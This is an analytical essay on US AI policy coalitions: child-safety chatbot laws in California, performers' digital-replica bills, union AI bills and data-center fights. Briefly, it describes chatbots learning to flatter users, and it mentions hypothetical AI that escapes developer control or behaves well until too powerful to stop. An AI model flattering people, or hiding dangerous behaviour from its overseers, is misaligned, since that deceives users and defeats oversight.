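Legislators could have fixed much of this by changing definitions, and they had an example to follow in the European Union's AI Act. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), describes AB 1064 as modeled on that act. The bill adopted the act's four risk levels but left out its separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, including those that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train. Under the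 EU act, developers of these models must assess, reduce, and report on "systemic" risks.

According to Common Sense Media's fact sheet, *AB 1064*, amendments soon removed the bill's audits, risk assessments, incident reports, labels and standards board, and reduced its projected cost from several million dollars to the low hundreds of thousands. By the time the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) took up the bill that July, it consisted mostly of prohibitions. The final text barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*.

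Newsom's veto message, which the California Legislature reprinted, warned that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on conversational AI for minors, and said that minors needed to learn how to use it. This objection does not obviously apply to the audits, since a company can submit to an audit and keep its teenage customers. The provisions most useful for frontier oversight had already been removed months before the veto, apparently in large part because they were expensive.

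The removal of the audits only partly fits Anton Leicht's prediction that bargaining strips out provisions without strong backing. He was thinking of frontier clauses attached to someone else's bill, whereas here the bill's own sponsor wanted the audits. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Transformer that the version without them was "watered-down". Evidently, audits can be the first provision dropped even when a child-safety group asked for them.

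Weiss argues that this kind of testing would benefit everyone, not only children, because testers would look for the harm a product does and how to stop it. Chatbots flatter their users, and Sonia Livingstone, the LSE psychologist, considers adults as open to persuasion and manipulation as children. She also dismisses the idea of dealing with the problem by teaching children not to trust systems they will probably use for decades.

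Their argument is strong for manipulation. Developers train chatbots partly on what users like, and users like praise, so chatbots can learn to flatter excessively even though their makers did not intend it. This is a small example of the problem that worries people who study loss of control. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because that risk needs separate tests. Weiss's organization also emphasizes age checks, which he calls the "linchpin" of most rules for children, but these do nothing for adults.

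### The ballot initiative with OpenAI

Common Sense Media first planned to strengthen AB 1064 and try the legislature again, as it said in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*. A week after the veto, it filed a ballot initiative that reused much of the bill's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. In California, a campaign that collects enough signatures can put a law directly to the voters, and the governor cannot veto it.

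OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, filed a ballot initiative to rival Common Sense Media's. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's proposal mostly repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's added new bans on what AI systems could offer children. Under both proposals, the initiative with more "yes" votes would win. OpenAI had the money to make that contest very expensive for a nonprofit.

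On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it wrote the text and that OpenAI fully supported it. The measure would have required age checks, parental controls and alerts to parents when a child showed signs of self-harm. It would have banned advertising aimed at children and stopped chatbots from simulating romance with them. It would also have required yearly risk assessments and independent audits. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) would have required companies to submit the audit reports to the state.

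A frontier company had therefore endorsed independent audits of its products, three months after it helped defeat a bill from which audits had been removed. In return, Common Sense Media accepted a merged measure without two things it had wanted, a school cellphone ban and a right for families to sue AI companies, according to a report on MEXC. Only the attorney general would have enforced the measure. OpenAI planned to spend at least $10 million to get it onto the ballot, according to the same report.

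James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, presented the deal as tactical, saying he would use any political tool that got children most of what they needed. Two of his recent allies, Tech Oversight California and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), which had supported AB 1064, sent lawmakers a letter opposing the measure. Their main objection, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, was that the measure protected children only against "severe harms", defined so narrowly that emotional distress caused by a chatbot would not count. The letter also claimed that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing California consumer protections.

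John Bennett, who runs CITED's initiative, also objected that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the advocates who had been working together on legislation. His other complaint was that if voters passed the measure, any later change would need a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature. Bennett thought OpenAI might want this because it would make it harder for lawmakers to respond to new dangers as the technology changed. The problem is similar to Leicht's worry that a mass movement would be stuck with outdated demands.

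A bigger protest came in March, when more than two dozen organizations wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the initiative and dissolve its ballot committee, Decrypt reported. They made the same complaints about narrow definitions and families' ability to sue, and added that a company facing lawsuits over teenage suicides should not write its own rules. Signers included EPIC, the Center for Humane Technology and Encode, whose co-executive director, Adam Billen, said OpenAI should "withdraw from the ballot".

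Encode's signature matters because the group also campaigns on catastrophic risk. The dispute set a child-safety group and a frontier company against other child-safety groups, rather than one camp against the other. Encode, which belongs to both camps, sided with the critics. It used some of its standing to help in a dispute about children's chatbots, and it would need to ask for the same sort of help later on a frontier bill.

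Common Sense Media was backing legislation again before the end of March. In its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026), Steyer praised a bill from Bauer-Kahan, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks and Senator Padilla. That bill, SB 1119, led to California's new chatbot rules. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. Newsom signed it on September 10 as one of 13 bills on children's online safety (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

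OpenAI supported the final text only after what one person close to the talks described to Forlini as moments of "intense negotiation". Some critics of the January deal got much of what they wanted, including the right of families to sue. Still, child advocates did not all agree, and an early California legislative committee analysis listed Encode among the bill's supporters and the Children's Advocacy Institute among its opponents.

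### Audits under Adam's Law

SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, restores much of the original AB 1064 without the standards board. From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. It must also submit to independent audits, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury, according to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). Padilla's office says the attorney general will oversee a system for reporting incidents.

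The definition of a companion chatbot depends on what a system can do, so Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots. This helps anyone who wants outside scrutiny of frontier companies, because several firms that build the most capable models will have to document risks before release and let an auditor check their work. They will need staff and procedures for both.

But outsiders may not learn much from the audits. A mid-2026 version of the bill, described in another California Legislature analysis, would have required the attorney general to publish a yearly report summarizing every audit and to give researchers access to anonymized data. According to the summary of the enacted law, the attorney general may request an audit report "for cause", and the report is then confidential. Padilla's office also describes a limited right for families to sue, covering only failures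 over crisis referrals, notice to parents, default settings and harmful outputs. Public prosecutors, but not parents, could therefore act against a company that skimped on its risk assessment.

Companies can also avoid nearly all of these duties by excluding minors. They must then check users' ages and explain how they do so, but they need no risk assessment or audit. Forlini reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. Such an exemption makes sense in a child-safety law but not in frontier oversight, because banning 16-year-old customers does not make a model any less able to help with a cyberattack.

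Miles Brundage worries about a patchwork of laws, each aimed at one risk, and his worry looks well founded here. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, makes large developers publish their safety practices but does not require an independent audit. The state will therefore rely largely on OpenAI's own account of ChatGPT's safeguards against biological weapons, even though an auditor will check whether ChatGPT protects teenagers from flattery and self-harm. Under Brundage's preferred federal framework, a single audit could cover both.

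The patchwork is less of a problem for age checks. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires them, and Eichen and Leong think largely the same methods will meet both states' requirements.

Business groups argued that audits were premature. In a 2026 letter on SB 1119, CalChamber's coalition said that too few firms could audit AI systems, that audits put sensitive business information at risk, and that the bill gave the attorney general too much power to write rules. The shortage of auditors would be even worse for frontier risks. But a legal duty to undergo audits creates paying customers for auditors, and some firms that learn to audit chatbots for child safety may later take on other kinds of testing.

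Common Sense Media is building some of this capacity itself. In May 2026 it opened the Youth AI Safety Institute, which will test the AI products that children use most, publish the results, and release evaluations that developers can run on their own models. Common Sense Media (2026) compares the institute's work to crash-test ratings for cars. One partner is Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for examining how AI models behave, so people with skills relevant to frontier models will be working on children's products. The institute's funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Common Sense Media says funders have no control over the results. That will be easier to judge after the institute publishes a harsh verdict on ChatGPT or Claude.

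### Conservative families and young people

Child safety also gives frontier-safety groups a way to reach religious and social conservatives. The Alliance for a Better Future, a coalition of religious and socially conservative groups, started in March 2026 with plans to spend at least eight figures that year. According to *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (Mitchell, 2026), the coalition's policy council draws on nine organizations, including the American Principles Project, the Institute for Family Studies, the Family Policy Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an anti-pornography group.

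The Alliance wants child-safety rules in state and federal law, and it opposes industry efforts to eliminate state protections. That puts it at odds with a Republican White House, which Mitchell says had tried at least twice to block state child-safety bills, in Utah and Florida. The Alliance's chief executive, Janet Kelly, says the aim is to make "great AI with American values". In *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* (Macias, 2026), she says policymakers should consider workers and creators as well as children. The Alliance did not include catastrophic risk among the aims it set out at its launch.

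The Institute for Family Studies signed the September 2026 Senate letter on catastrophic risk. It also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, as did the parents' group Parents RISE!, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. These signatures show that a conservative family organization will sign alongside groups that want to halt frontier development, but not that it would call in a favor from a Republican senator to get an audit clause.

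Youth organizations have been more willing to include catastrophic risk among their own demands. Encode's 2024 platform, AI 2030, contained 22 recommendations to world leaders and covered global catastrophic risk alongside disinformation and effects on work. Young campaigners have their own stake in the issue because they can expect to live with AI's long-term effects for longer than the legislators they lobby.

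*Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, October 2026) covers another set of demands from a youth-led group. The group wanted protection against digital fakes, products designed to help and protect people, and continued freedom for states to pass their own laws. Although the headline mentions only protections for young users, the group listed preventing catastrophic risk first among its top goals.

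## What brings actors, writers and musicians to frontier safety?

Creative workers entered AI politics because software could copy their voices, faces and work, and others could sell the result. Their dispute is about consent and money, and a government cannot use a rule on who gets paid to judge whether a model is dangerous. But actors, directors and musicians have also publicly backed measures against catastrophic risk, including a ban on superintelligence.

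### Consent, pay and disclosure

A digital replica is a realistic computer-made copy of a real person's voice or appearance. Performers want to be asked and paid before anyone uses one. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA struck for 118 days in 2023, partly over this, and won contract terms on consent and pay. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed two bills at the union's headquarters. SAG-AFTRA says AB 2602 requires performers' informed consent before anyone uses their replicas, and AB 1836 updates the protections for dead performers. A year later the union welcomed another California likeness law, SB 683, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’*.

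Consent rules do not restrict the use of invented performers, so the actors' union bargained for a charge on AI film characters in its 2026 contract talks (Swezey, 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters*). The "Tilly tax" is named after Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actress" that a production company unveiled in 2025.

The conflict over training data is harder to settle. Generative models learn from enormous amounts of text, images and recordings, many of them under copyright. Creators want developers to ask permission, or at least to pay. Developers reply that training is fair use, the part of US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025, in a case that authors had brought against Anthropic, federal judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.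 Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book.

SAG-AFTRA's position on AI training is fairly mild. In March 2026 it responded to a White House policy framework that would preempt state AI laws. The union agreed with the administration that courts should decide disputes over unauthorized training, without new legislation, and asked for licensing deals in which it could bargain over terms and revenue shares. TheWrap's headline, *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*, is slightly misleading. The union strongly supported the proposed law against replica abuse, and TheWrap quoted nothing from it on preemption.

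Creators also want developers to disclose what they trained their models on, because creators cannot demand payment for uses of their work that they don't know about. California's AB 2013, which Newsom signed in 2024, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

### The NO FAKES Act

SAG-AFTRA's main federal bill would give everyone, famous or not, a national right and leave existing state protections in place. The table summarizes the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) as the Judiciary Committee amended it.

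| Part of the bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Definition | Cover highly realistic computer-generated voices and images that people can readily identify as a real person, in a performance the person never gave or that someone has fundamentally altered |
| The right | Let each person authorize or refuse replicas. Nobody could sell the right outright while alive. It would last 10 years after death, and up to 70 if the heirs kept renewing it |
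| Licenses | Require a signed document that describes the intended uses, for at most 10 years (5 for minors, with a court's approval). Licenses under a union contract that deals with replicas would be exempt |
| Liability | Let people sue anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorized replica, or knowingly offers a tool designed or marketed for making them |
| Exceptions | Protect news, documentary, commentary, satire and parody, unless the replica is sexually explicit |
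| Platforms | Shield sites that remove a replica after a valid notice. Sites built on user uploads would also have to remove matching copies that people post later |
| Damages | Start at $5,000 per work for an individual and reach $750,000 per work for a platform that made no good-faith effort, or the victim's losses plus the violator's profits if that is more |
| State law | Override state claims over replicas in expressive works, except claims that existed on January 2, 2025, and laws on sexual or election-related replicas |

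The exemption for union contracts is valuable to SAG-AFTRA because it would let the union negotiate its own terms in place of the statutory ones. The bill is also lenient toward AI developers. A company that offers a general-purpose video generator would not be liable for replicas its customers publish, unless it had designed or marketed the product for that purpose. This probably helps explain why OpenAI, YouTube and IBM appear alongside SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild, the American Federation of Musicians and the major record labels in the list of endorsers in Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes Passes* (2026). The bill has no provisions on training data or dangerous capabilities.

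The bill's main opponents object on free speech grounds. In *Tell Congress*, a call to action from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship and miss the real privacy harms. The takedown procedure gives this objection some force. Someone who wants a video removed can sign the notice electronically, but the person who posted it must sign a reply by hand in front of a notary. A cautious platform would remove whatever anyone complained about. The bill does set a penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false notice, which should deter some abuse.

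The committee approved NO FAKES unanimously in June 2026. On September 30, Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, and Senator Ted Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he worried about satire and about the AI videos President Trump likes to share, and that a plan to fold the bill into a wider package on preemption and children's safety had already failed. Cruz had blocked a separate AI safety bill the day before. NO FAKES stalled even though unions, studios and OpenAI all wanted it, and frontier bills that ask much more of developers are likely to have less industry support.

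### From SB 1047 to a ban on superintelligence

Artists first organized around catastrophic risk in September 2024, over SB 1047. The California bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) reported that SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her wrote to Newsom urging him to sign. More than 125 Hollywood figures, including Ava DuVernay, Jane Fonda and Mark Ruffalo, then signed an open letter saying the bill was "not about protecting artists" but about protecting everyone, the Daily Dot reported. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill* called the campaign the first organized celebrity effort for AI rules beyond the industry's direct interests. Another letter, posted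 on the website of the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA, 2024), asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and the training-data bill AB 2013. He signed AB 2013 and vetoed SB 1047.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a much more radical document, the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It soon had almost 65,000 signatures, and the institute listed the musicians Kate Bush and Grimes and the actors Natasha Lyonne, Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt among the signers. The statement's list of concerns starts with human economic obsolescence and ends with possible extinction, so a songwriter worried about being replaced could sign it without a view on extinction.

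In a video quoted in TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development*, Gordon-Levitt asked why companies could not build one tool for curing diseases and another for national security, instead of a single product that does everything, and answered that the single product makes more money. He then described AI that poses as a friend or lover, seduces children and undermines democracy. In the message accompanying his signature, which PC Gamer reprinted, he said this was what the companies meant by "superintelligence".

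Most frontier-safety advocates' main worry about superintelligence is losing control of it. His preference for narrow tools is relevant to that danger, because a system built only to study proteins has fewer ways to escape control than a general agent. But much of his complaint is about companion chatbots and advertising, and a company could drop both and keep building superintelligence. He and the institute agree on the demand but only partly on the reasons for it. PauseAI US accepts similar differences among its own supporters.

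SAG-AFTRA endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* as an organization in March 2026. The declaration grew out of a meeting in New Orleans. According to The Verge, leading figures in AI safety had invited union representatives, church leaders and political organizers from the left and right. Gordon-Levitt, actress Frances Fisher, the union's general counsel Jeffrey Bennett and several members of its Los Angeles board also signed as individuals.

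*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* would prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. It also calls for off-switches on powerful systems, independent review before companies develop systems that may be hard to control, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. It does not call for copyright licensing or for consent to digital replicas. Its closest provisions are labels on AI-generated content and a right to delete personal data from training sets. SAG-AFTRA therefore signed a program made up mostly of other groups' demands, which is stronger evidence of support for frontier safety than signing a list headed by its own bill would be.

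### Where the two agendas meet

If a developer paid for every book, journal and song it trained on and got consent for every voice, writers and performers would have most of what they asked for. The model might still help someone grow a pathogen, because it would learn the same virology from licensed journals as from pirated copies.

Licensing could slow development if it became expensive enough, and PauseAI wants to ban training on copyrighted work partly for that reason. Anthropic raised $13 billion from investors in the same month as its settlement, which suggests that paying is no great obstacle for a leading company. A right to refuse would have more effect, since developers would lose any material that owners withheld. But SAG-AFTRA wants licensing to thrive, and a union that earns a share of licensing revenue has some reason to want the AI companies that buy licenses to keep growing.

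Disclosure of training data is more useful to both sides. Some developers try to make models safer by removing dangerous biology papers from the training data, and an outside inspector would want to verify the removal. A disclosure law written for copyright owners might produce a suitable record, but the record would have to be detailed, because the inspector could learn almost nothing from an entry such as "scientific articles".

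Both camps also want companies to be held responsible for harm, but NO FAKES is a poor model for frontier liability. It mainly targets people who publish replicas and tools made to produce them, and it protects the makers of general-purpose systems, the companies that frontier-safety groups want to hold responsible. A frontier law with the same structure would exempt most of the firms it was meant to cover. SAG-AFTRA has endorsed both the bill and the declaration, under which developers would be liable for inadequate safety controls. These positions are compatible because the bill limits developers' liability only for replicas.

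### What artists have put in

An actor's video about superintelligence reaches people who would never read an analysis of SB 1047, and entertainment outlets such as TheWrap cover it. How much of this attention goes to catastrophic risk depends on what the actor says, and Gordon-Levitt spent much of his time on chatbots. A month before the October statement, he made a video for the *New York Times* attacking Meta's chatbots over their "synthetic intimacy" with minors.

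SAG-AFTRA also has experience turning vague worries about AI into enforceable terms. Its executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told an AFL-CIO summit in March 2026 that collective bargaining had been the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate the technology, according to Bloomberg's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). That may well be true on a film set, but the union bargains with studios, which mostly use AI systems that other companies build. A strike can stop a studio from replacing an actor, but it doesn't stop OpenAI from training its next model. With developers, the union has to rely on public pressure. For example, it issued a statement, reprinted by Fanboy Factor, calling Google's safeguards against copied performances inadequate.

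The union's letter on SB 1047 was probably the biggest political risk artists have taken for frontier oversight. Governor Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, and the union needed his goodwill for its own bills. Several actors also lobbied him in public. Mark Hamill and Frances Fisher posted appeals for the bill, and the signers of the open letter reminded Newsom that they had voted for him.

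SAG-AFTRA has campaigned on a much larger scale for the NO FAKES bill than for frontier safety. According to Gadget Review's *16,000 SAG-AFTRA Members Demand Congress Crack Down on AI Fakes*, 16,000 of its members pressed Congress to pass the bill. Artists' groups were absent from the September 2026 Senate letter on advanced AI, although SAG-AFTRA had endorsed independent oversight six months earlier. Frontier-safety groups have something to offer in return for more help. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for instance, already asks for a way for creators to opt out of AI training, and could lobby for that in exchange for the union's help with an audit bill.

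## Do labor unions want the same rules?

Most union members are more likely to encounter AI as software that sets their schedule, scores their work or recommends firing them than as a copy of their voice or face. Unions therefore want rules mainly for employers, though a few of their demands would also apply to the companies that build frontier AI. Their agenda clashes most clearly with that of catastrophic-risk advocates over data centers, because some unions represent the people who build them.

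### From the AFL-CIO's principles to "No Robo Bosses"

The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats AI as one more technology for unions to negotiate over. Under its principles, employers would have to bargain with workers before adopting AI and give advance notice if it threatened jobs. Displaced workers would get income support and retraining. Employers would also need workers' consent to collect data about them, and a person would have to review automated decisions. The federation fears that employers will use surveillance against unions, for example with software that alerts a manager when someone says the word "union".

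The AFL-CIO wants employers to use AI to improve jobs rather than eliminate millions of them, but it does not ask for a ban on replacing workers. Some unions go further, such as the Teamsters, who want to keep robotaxis and self-driving trucks off the road unless a human "safety operator" is on board, according to *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026).

California's SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have written part of the AFL-CIO's program into law. The state's labor federation sponsored the bill. In September 2025 the Senate passed it 28 to 9 and the Assembly passed it 45 to 17, according to the office of its author, Sen. McNerney. It covered "automated decision systems", meaning software whose scores or recommendations assist or replace a person's judgment.

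Suppose a warehouse buys software that ranks packers by speed and recommends firing the slowest. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) would have required the employer to notify the packers in writing at least 30 days before using it. The notice would have described the software's maker, the data it used and any quota it measured. The employer could not have fired anyone based on the ranking alone. If it relied mainly on the ranking, a person would have had to review the ranking and any other relevant evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluation. A fired packer could then have requested the past year's data about her that the software had mainly used.

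The reviewer could still have fired her. The law firm Fisher Phillips noted that earlier versions had given workers a right to appeal, and that the final version did not require the reviewer to overturn the software's recommendation. Legislators also left out or weakened several other things the AFL-CIO wants.

| What the AFL-CIO wants | What SB 7 would have done |
|---|---|
| Bargaining before an employer adopts AI | No duty to bargain, but a union contract could waive the bill's rules if it protected workers from management by algorithm |
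| Consent to data collection | Notice only |
| Human review of automated decisions | Required when an employer relied mainly on software to discipline or fire a worker, or to cut off a contractor's access to work |
| A right to appeal | None in the final text |
| Limits on surveillance | A ban on using software to profile workers for exercising their legal rights, or to collect data for undisclosed purposes |
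| Protection against replacement | None |
| Significant financial penalties | A $500 civil penalty, with punitive damages possible in court |

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) reports that he objected to "overly broad restrictions" on employers and said that forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency partly covered the subject, without explaining how. His objection was fair for the duty to notify workers, which applied to software that materially affected almost anything about a job, including training and the assignment of tasks. A large employer might have had to describe dozens of tools. But the ban on firing people by software alone was narrow, so that objection doesn't explain why he rejected the ban too.

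Unions came back in 2026 with nine AI bills and told Newsom that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that he signed seven and vetoed two that concerned health care workers. One of the seven was SB 947, the successor to SB 7. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) says the law bars employers from using AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight and corroborating data. Other new laws require more information about layoffs caused by AI and ban software that infers workers' emotions.

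Newsom might have signed a revised bill anyway, but he was expected to run for president and had an obvious reason to please unions, which can offer endorsements and volunteers. Frontier-safety groups have little of that kind to offer. On the day of the final signings, the federation celebrated five new laws, all about workplaces or health care, so its success did not directly advance frontier oversight.

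### Union demands that reach AI developers

Whistleblower protection is probably the best match between the two agendas. The AFL-CIO wants it for anyone, in government or private industry, who reports harm or misuse of AI. That would include an engineer who reports that a frontier company skipped a safety test. SB 7 would not have helped the engineer, because it protected only workers who used their rights under the bill or reported violations of it. It did cover independent contractors, whom legislators removed from the whistleblower protections in SB 53, California's frontier AI law. A union could campaign to restore that coverage for the contractors' sake, whatever it thinks about superintelligence.

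The AFL-CIO also wants to hold AI companies liable when their systems harm workers or the public, with penalties large enough to make companies develop safe systems. The federation was mainly thinking of workplaces, but taken literally, the proposal would also cover a cyberattack by a model that had escaped its developer's control. A frontier-safety lobbyist could use nearly the same wording.

Unions and catastrophic-risk advocates have less in common on disclosure. A packer needs to know her quota, and a regulator of frontier AI needs to know what a new model can do, so a notice written for one is nearly useless to the other. The two groups have more in common on job data. Anton Leicht, the critic of mass safety movements, told Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that AI companies hold some of the best evidence on whether businesses are using AI to assist workers or to replace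 them. He wants governments to have access to it. A law granting that access would give unions evidence about jobs and also get frontier companies used to reporting to the government on how people use their models.

SB 7's exemption for union contracts would make no sense in a law on frontier AI. A union might reasonably give up some of the bill's rules for better terms, since its own members bear the consequences, but no union or employer could waive a biological-weapons test on behalf of everyone a pathogen might kill.

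Bargaining also comes too late for some of the dangers that frontier-safety groups fear. The AFL-CIO wants the public to decide "how, when and if new technology is deployed", but that covers only deployment. It does want unions involved in publicly funded AI research, largely because workers know what their jobs require. But if a frontier company trained a dangerous model with its own money and never sold it to an employer, a union contract would give nobody the right to inspect it.

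### Electricians and the data-center moratorium

An AI boom means work for construction unions. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union (UA), told Fortune (2026) that its membership was at a record high and that, according to an internal survey, its members were working on over 90% of US data-center projects. He argued that if the union refused the work, companies would build the data centers anyway. That may be true if one union acts alone, but nobody else could take the work under a legal moratorium, which McManus also opposes. When Representative Frank Pallone endorsed a national moratorium in July 2026, UA's *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds* (2026) told members that McManus would keep fighting for their jobs.

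Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, shows how hard it is to satisfy all these groups at once. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws with three kinds of protection. The federal government would have to approve AI products before release, partly to make sure they did not threaten "the future of humanity". The laws would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the companies' wealth with the public. Any data center built afterward would have to meet local and environmental conditions and create union jobs, with prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which settle pay and working conditions before construction starts.

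So the bill offers something to people worried about extinction, office workers and electricians. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) nevertheless asked its members to oppose federal bans on data centers, according to MultiState. The union wants labor agreements and apprenticeships too, but on projects that go ahead now. IBEW's *‘Essential to the Future of AI’* (2026) describes a toolkit for members to lobby their representatives. When the House version appeared in June, the office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez listed nine cosponsors and no union.

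Other bills offer the electricians better terms. A Michigan bill, for instance, would deny data centers special electricity rates unless they met similar labor standards, but it wouldn't ban construction. E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* reports that Colorado Democrats shelved a bill to regulate data centers after unions opposed it, even though the main sponsor had added tax incentives to win them over. Union opposition also helped defeat bills in Illinois and Pennsylvania.

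By September 2026 some unions had formally partnered with the AI industry. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that AI companies and unions launched a joint group to defend data centers, and Bomey names OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone among the partners of the electricians and plumbers. NABTU, the federation of building-trades unions, has its own partnership with OpenAI, mainly to train construction workers but also covering "constructive engagement around policy development". An audit of OpenAI's models would take no work away from electricians, so they have no strong reason to oppose one, but they might still hesitate to campaign for it against a partner.

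Other unions disagree with the building trades. Reynolds found in *Some Nevada unions love data centers* (2026) that some Nevada unions wanted more projects and others wanted a moratorium, though the dispute had not yet caused a serious rift. The AFL-CIO is also divided nationally, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). Some members see data centers as a source of work, while others see AI as a technology that will eventually take their jobs. In November the labor organizer Stephen Lerner argued in Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026) that unions should oppose data centers.

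This division matters a lot to PauseAI, but much less to a group that mainly wants audits and incident reports. An AFL-CIO campaign to halt frontier development would anger some of the federation's largest unions, but campaigning for whistleblower protection or safety tests would not eliminate any construction jobs.

### How frontier-safety groups court workers

Frontier-safety groups have mostly approached unions on the issue of jobs. The Alliance for Secure AI can show unions its job-loss website, but the count depends on which layoffs employers choose to blame on AI. Leicht told Schneider that some firms already attribute layoffs to AI because it makes a convenient story. Many other firms presumably replace people without announcing it, so the total could be too high or too low. California's new law on layoff notices may eventually provide better figures.

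Some frontier-safety groups also signed the unions' letter to Congress, and unions have supported frontier-safety efforts in a few cases. SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, so at least one union has endorsed a binding frontier bill. The service workers' union SEIU helped less directly. In June 2026 it signed a letter from more than 130 groups against a federal bill that would have frozen state AI rules for three years, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). Defeating that bill would protect state frontier laws, but SEIU could oppose it to protect state laws on wages and health care, without caring about catastrophic risk.

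No union signed the September 2026 Senate letter on frontier standards, and the letter gives no reason. The organizers may not have asked any, or unions may have declined. The text published by Americans for Responsible Innovation mentions whistleblower protection and children's chatbots as other subjects for Congress, but not jobs or working conditions. Union leaders would have found little in it to show their members, which might have discouraged them from signing, though this is a guess.

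### Could unrest over jobs produce a ban?

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, give workers a far larger role. They propose that people who fear extinction should use anger about lost jobs to win a lasting international ban on advanced AI research. Their argument has five steps:

1. A lasting ban needs sustained political pressure, and abstract warnings about extinction are unlikely to supply it.
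2. AI replaces workers faster than they can find new work or retrain. Some don't try, because they expect AI to take the next job too.
3. Displaced workers, and others who expect to be displaced, become angry enough to act. Unions organize them, and small businesses that AI threatens may join in.
4. Labor movements coordinate across borders, since workers in many countries face the same threat.
5. Governments freeze AI at a level where it cannot take many more jobs, which also protects humanity from more powerful systems.

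This plan depends on rapid automation. If automation is gradual, new kinds of work have time to appear, governments can make small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might, for now, have to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as labor protections, taxes on AI deployment, and income transfers like a universal basic income.

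Sterri and Skjelbred offer the plan as an alternative to a proposal by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to let AI accidents happen and use them to build support for a ban. Accidents are unpredictable. A company can dismiss a small one as a glitch that it has fixed, and a very large one may come too late. There may be no useful accident if a dangerous system behaves well until it is too powerful to stop. Mass unemployment is harder to explain away. Sterri and Skjelbred also consider it less wrong to permit, because society generally lets firms replace workers with machines if they give proper notice, whereas deliberately allowing dangerous accidents is closer to terrorism. They concede that their strategy is "ethically dubious" at the very least.

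They also acknowledge that the plan has dangers. Mass unemployment could give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI. It could also bring authoritarian governments to power and make international cooperation harder, in which case the unrest would undermine the ban it was supposed to produce.

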